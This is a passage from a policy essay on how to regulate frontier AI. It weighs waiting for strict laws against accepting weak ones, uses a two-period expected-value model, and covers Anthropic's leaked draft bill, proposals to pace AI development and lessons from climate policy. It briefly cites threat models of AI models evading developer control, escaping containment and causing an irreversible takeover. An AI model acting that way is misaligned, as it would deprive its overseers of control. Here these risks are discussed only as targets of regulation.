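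The government would therefore collect information and hire experts now. Developers would report confidentially on their most advanced models, and auditors would check their safety plans. Employees could warn officials about a serious danger even if the company had broken no law. Agencies would hire more specialists than they currently need and perhaps keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies. The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money on it. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent, and they consider even that far too little.

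This moves most of the cost from companies to taxpayers, which should reduce the industry's opposition. But Winter and Bullock understate the cost that companies would still bear. They describe the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The department's estimate works out to 1,000 hours a year for each of five companies, which is still a small burden for a large developer.

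The main objection is that restrictions may come too late. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation might no longer be enough if severe risks appeared. Some of their own evidence adds to the worry, since they note that people tend to underestimate exponential growth and that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. If officials discovered a danger that would become serious in six months, and Congress took 18 months to restrict it, the danger would be serious for a year before officials had the power to stop it.

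Winter and Bullock reply that rules written too early often miss their target. The personal computer made a 1992 law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost at once. They also chose not to recommend broader emergency powers, since a government could use them to punish its opponents or entrench itself. That is a serious reason for caution, but it means their strategy depends on new legislation or on older powers that Congress did not design for AI.

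An if-then rule could fill part of the gap, because legislators would approve the restriction before anyone needed it. Two months after Winter and Bullock's essay appeared, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Under one option in the company's framework, an agency could act only on listed grounds, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. It might also need a court order, with temporary measures available in urgent cases. A power like this costs developers little in years when nobody uses it. Developers that distrust the agency will still factor in the risk of misuse, which the limits on its discretion are meant to reduce.

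## Should supporters of strict rules accept a weaker law now?

Supporters of strict rules often have to choose between a weak law that can pass now and a strong one that might pass later. The one-period model used so far compares bills by their benefit and their chance of passing, but it leaves out how a weak law affects the next attempt. A weak law can lead to a stronger one, or it can satisfy enough people that Congress leaves the subject alone for decades.

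A weak law may be replaced quickly or last for decades, and American environmental law has examples of both. The Air Quality Act of 1967 left most standards to the states and gave the federal government little power to enforce them. Congress replaced it with the much stricter Clean Air Act three years later. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 existing chemicals without testing them first. The Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. Congress did not overhaul the law until 2016.

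### The case for accepting

By June 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not decided whether to sign it. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, law professor Salib (2025) urged people who worry about catastrophic risk to accept the bill as a win. Salib was answering Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who agreed that such risks needed targeted rules but wanted Congress to write them.

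Critics objected to vague terms, a shortage of enforcement staff and a heavier burden on small companies. Salib replied that these objections apply to almost any law. Salib argued that critics should reject a decent bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to believe that a legislature will offer it, and saw no sign that Congress would. Salib also argued that a first state law could not create a confusing patchwork, because it had nothing to conflict with. Other states could copy it, and Congress could override state laws later if they became a problem.

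Much of this has held up. Congress had still not passed such a law 18 months later, and the three states that acted did copy from one another, although they used California's text as the model. Illinois added a yearly audit just over nine months after California's governor signed SB 53, so a weak law in one state did not prevent a stronger one in another. But the RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably risky releases before it took effect, so New York got much less than Salib had hoped for.

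Salib was writing to people who considered the bill badly designed or wanted Congress to act instead. Someone who considers a bill too weak can accept Salib's whole argument and still refuse to support the bill if a better one is likely soon. That prospect was implausible in June 2025 but is much more plausible after the incidents of 2026 and the Democrats' victory in November.

A weak law can also give the government practice. *Radical Optionality* and Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) both argue that the federal government must build expertise before it urgently needs it. Bullock therefore sees value in a federal law even if the Commerce Department runs it badly at first, because later officials would already have legal powers when they wanted to use them.

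### The case for refusing

A law can be too weak to change what companies do. Bullock's example is xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a short framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Bullock expects a similar problem with the Illinois audits, because developers choose and pay their auditors, who will therefore compete to cause the least trouble. The law also gives no state agency explicit power to write stricter rules for auditors.

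Passing a law also uses up political will. A member of Congress who has voted for an "AI safety act" can tell voters that the problem is solved, and a committee that has spent a year on one AI bill may not want to start another. This effect is hard to measure. Illinois is evidence against it, though a state legislature can return to a subject more easily than Congress can.

Preemption is a more definite danger. The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock worries less about losing existing state laws than about losing the ones states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks may be harder to deny. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so blocking them might lock in an inadequate 2026 framework indefinitely. The three-year limit would help only if Congress let the preemption expire.

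### A model with two periods

Suppose a weak law can pass now and a strong law may become possible in a second period, when AI is more capable and good rules are worth more. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the weak law has a benefit of 1 in the first period and 2 in the second, and the strong law would have a benefit of 20 in the second. If supporters refuse the weak law, the strong one has a 30 percent chance of passing. If they accept it, that chance becomes a, which may be higher or lower than 30 percent.

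The expected benefit of accepting is

1 + a × 20 + (1 − a) × 2 = 3 + 18a.

The expected benefit of refusing depends on the rules already in force. If there are none, it is 0.3 × 20 = 6. If the weak law is a federal one that would override equally valuable state laws, refusing keeps those laws in force, and the expected benefit is 1 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 8.4.

| Chance of a strong law after accepting (a) | Accept | Refuse, no rules in force | Refuse, equally good state laws in force |
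|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 30% | 8.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

If the weak law raises the chance of a strong one, supporters should accept it, whether there are no rules now or it would replace state laws that are just as good. If it lowers the chance to 20 percent, they should still accept it where no rules exist, because the protection in the meantime is worth more than the lost chance, but they should refuse it where it would replace equally good state laws. The break-even chance is about 17 percent where there are no rules. It is exactly 30 percent where there are equally good state laws, so the decision there depends only on whether the weak law makes a strong one more or less likely.

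California was in the first situation in 2025, when no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk. Congress is now closer to the second, because a weak federal law that overrode state laws would replace rules that already bind the largest developers.

People who expect serious danger soon should be more willing to accept a weak law, provided that it reduces that danger. If the weak law's benefit in the first period were 4 instead of 1, accepting it would be worth 7.8 even with only a 10 percent chance of a strong law later, compared with 6 for holding out where no rules exist.

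Nobody can measure a, but some provisions predictably raise or lower it. A federal floor lets states keep experimenting. A regulator with the power to raise standards can strengthen the law without another vote in Congress, and an expiry date forces legislators to reconsider it. A permanent ceiling with fixed standards has the opposite effect on a, because it limits state experiments and stays unchanged unless Congress chooses to act.

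### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe it, the draft had three main parts:

- **Blocking a model:** the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same thresholds as in California's law (50 people or $1 billion). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.
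- **Outside evaluators:** evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.
- **State laws:** the bill would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

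Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would license evaluators and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without going to court first. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

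Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Such a bill could leave the public worse off than no bill, at least in an emergency.

The most important criticism for the two-period model is that the draft's rules would have been hard to update. According to Hashim, the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also have overridden state laws, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim feared that it would prevent stronger regulation just as such regulation had become possible. But Hashim also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, models that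 escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could adopt those provisions without accepting the rest of the draft.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas from the company's June framework into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see what a bill might look like. Cimino wrote that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas about slowing AI development were too new to draft. Cimino also made an argument about political feasibility rather than safety, saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit state or federal regulation.

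Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this reply. Mowshowitz argues that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it, so the draft could anchor later negotiations. Anthropic's spokesperson had called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", which supports that reading. If the developer most associated with safety asks for little, a legislator may conclude that anything stricter is extreme.

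The two also disagreed about emergencies. Cimino compared the draft to workplace safety law, under which officials can ask a court to act quickly against an imminent danger, and said a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Because some AI accidents would be irreversible, Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down before arguing the case.

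It is also unclear how much the draft would have protected developers from abuse. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls. If export controls remained in force, the government could repeat the suspension of June 2026.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said in June that state rules should stay in place unless Congress matched or exceeded the company's own proposal. A law that enacted the whole proposal would meet this test by definition. But a stricter bill was already before Congress, so the test is a poor way to judge whether states should give up their laws.

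The company retreated in stages. Within days of the leak, Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption and clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz welcomed this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In December, Amodei acknowledged mistakes, said the team had gone beyond its intended task, and admitted he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

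The critics lost very little by refusing the weaker offer in this case, because Congress was not about to vote on the draft and a stronger bill already existed. A senator who must vote yes or no on a weak bill in the last week of a session has a harder choice. The critics also may not deserve all the credit for Amodei's position, because Amodei had begun calling for stricter measures before the leak.

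### Asking for more than can pass today

Supporters can publish a demanding proposal without expecting it to pass soon. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four tentative ways to slow the development of the most capable models:

1. **A temporary pause:** companies stop improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally.
2. **Computing quotas:** companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers, for example, and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish.
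3. **Older models for research:** companies may use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, or some other set period.
4. **A risk limit:** independent assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and the company must keep it below a ceiling.

The example of a risk limit shows why this group would find a reporting law inadequate. In it, development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the ceiling for each would be roughly 1 percent a month, which adds up to a combined risk of 40 percent after 17 months. The group calls this ceiling enormously high and contrasts it with the federal limit for aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The takeover probabilities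 are illustrative, but someone who believes anything close to them will value the strict law very highly.

Proposals like these could make others look moderate. By the formula given earlier, waiting nine months to use a new model for research would set a company back by about 54 days if the model made research 25 percent faster. Amodei's later proposal of a 60-to-90-day wait would set it back by 12 to 18 days. That wait is far stricter than anything a state has enacted, but it seems mild next to nine months. There is no sign that one proposal influenced the other.

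Evidence is mixed on whether extreme proposals help moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested a similar effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns with 2,772 participants. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect. If legislators react like these participants, an extreme AI bill may do little to help a moderate one. But legislators may react differently because they bargain over the wording of bills and can claim credit for a compromise.

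A stronger reason to write demanding proposals is that legislators may suddenly need one. The food and drug bill that alarmed American manufacturers in 1933 stalled in Congress for years. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress passed a new law the following June and added a requirement missing from the original bill, that companies show the government a new drug was safe before selling it. Years of work on the stalled bill had given legislators a text they could quickly strengthen. But waiting also did harm, since people died before the law passed.

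Preparation also matters for the pacing proposals. AI Futures Project thinks the government could require companies to slow down now with little setup, but that preparation would make a slowdown more effective and less costly. The pause is the simplest option to enforce, while the risk limit needs trained assessors with access to the companies. If a crisis came before anyone had prepared the better options, officials would probably choose a blunt one. The group spent less than a week on its ideas and hoped to produce a better-tested proposal within months.

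Campaigners can support a weaker law now and still push for strict rules, as Anthropic did. In the company's June 2026 essay, Amodei called for binding rules and explained why Anthropic had first backed transparency. In his view, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide evidence for better-aimed laws later. He wrote that such measures were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". By June 2026, after Mythos, he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate frontier models like airplanes.

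The weak laws therefore did not stop one of their main supporters from asking for more. Three months after the June essay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, which the earlier essay had not proposed. If Congress had enacted the June framework with a permanent ban on stronger state rules, Amodei, who had promoted the framework, would have considered the law out of date by September.

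### What climate policy suggests

Climate policy is the best-studied case of starting with easy measures and adding harder ones. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017), Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner observe that California and the European Union supported renewable energy before they put a price on carbon emissions. Economists usually prefer a carbon price because it cuts emissions at the lowest cost. But subsidies and targets for renewables made a carbon price easier to pass, because they created companies that wanted more climate policy and helped make clean technology cheaper.

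Michael Pahle and colleagues, in *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), turn this into a general method, using Germany and California as cases. They identify four barriers to stricter policy: high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and fear that other countries will not do their share. A good early policy lowers the barriers to the next one. In 2002, for example, California required utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. By 2018, after solar power had become much cheaper, the state could require 60 percent by 2030.

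With this method, supporters of AI rules can judge a weak law by whether it removes an obstacle to a stronger one, which is a better test than strictness alone. A law that trains federal examiners strengthens institutions. Small early audits can show what larger ones would cost. But AI safety laws create fewer allies than renewable energy subsidies did. Auditors and testing firms would gain from further requirements, but they are few, and those that developers pay may not want to offend their customers. Meckling and colleagues also warn that early policies can lock in poor choices and produce excessive profits for the companies they favor.

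The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding emission limits for industrialized countries, shows that a costly commitment can fail when it comes before political support for it. In July 1997, months before negotiators finished the text, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it in 2002 and promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but its emissions rose instead. In 2011 its government announced it would withdraw, saying compliance would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars.

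Kyoto partly succeeded. European countries met their joint target with help from the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. The commitment could therefore be sustained where governments had built support and institutions for it. The Senate's objection to exempting developing countries resembles the fear that limits on American AI companies would help Chinese ones. AI Futures Project replies that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to steal or copy from. That reply would not satisfy a senator who thinks Chinese companies could keep advancing on their own.

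The main weakness of the comparison with climate policy is speed. California took 16 years to move from its first renewable target to the 60 percent requirement. AI Futures Project supposes in its example that AI, at full speed, would take only 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. That is shorter than a two-year session of Congress. State legislatures have acted much faster than climate policymakers did, but even the nine months between the California and Illinois laws would be half of those 18 months.

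Mistakes are also easier to correct in climate policy than in AI policy. Governments can measure emissions every year and tighten a weak law if emissions remain too high, although the delay does lasting damage. A reporting law for AI may appear to work until a model causes a catastrophe. And while solar companies grew into a counterweight to the coal industry, the AI developers that would have to accept the next rule are becoming richer.

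Rapid AI progress makes a weak law more valuable now, because that law may be the only one in force when the danger arrives. Rapid progress also makes a promise to strengthen the law later worth less. Supporters of strict rules who accept a compromise can reduce that problem by writing later, stricter requirements into the same bill, such as an audit requirement with a fixed starting date or a rule that blocks releases if specified conditions are met.
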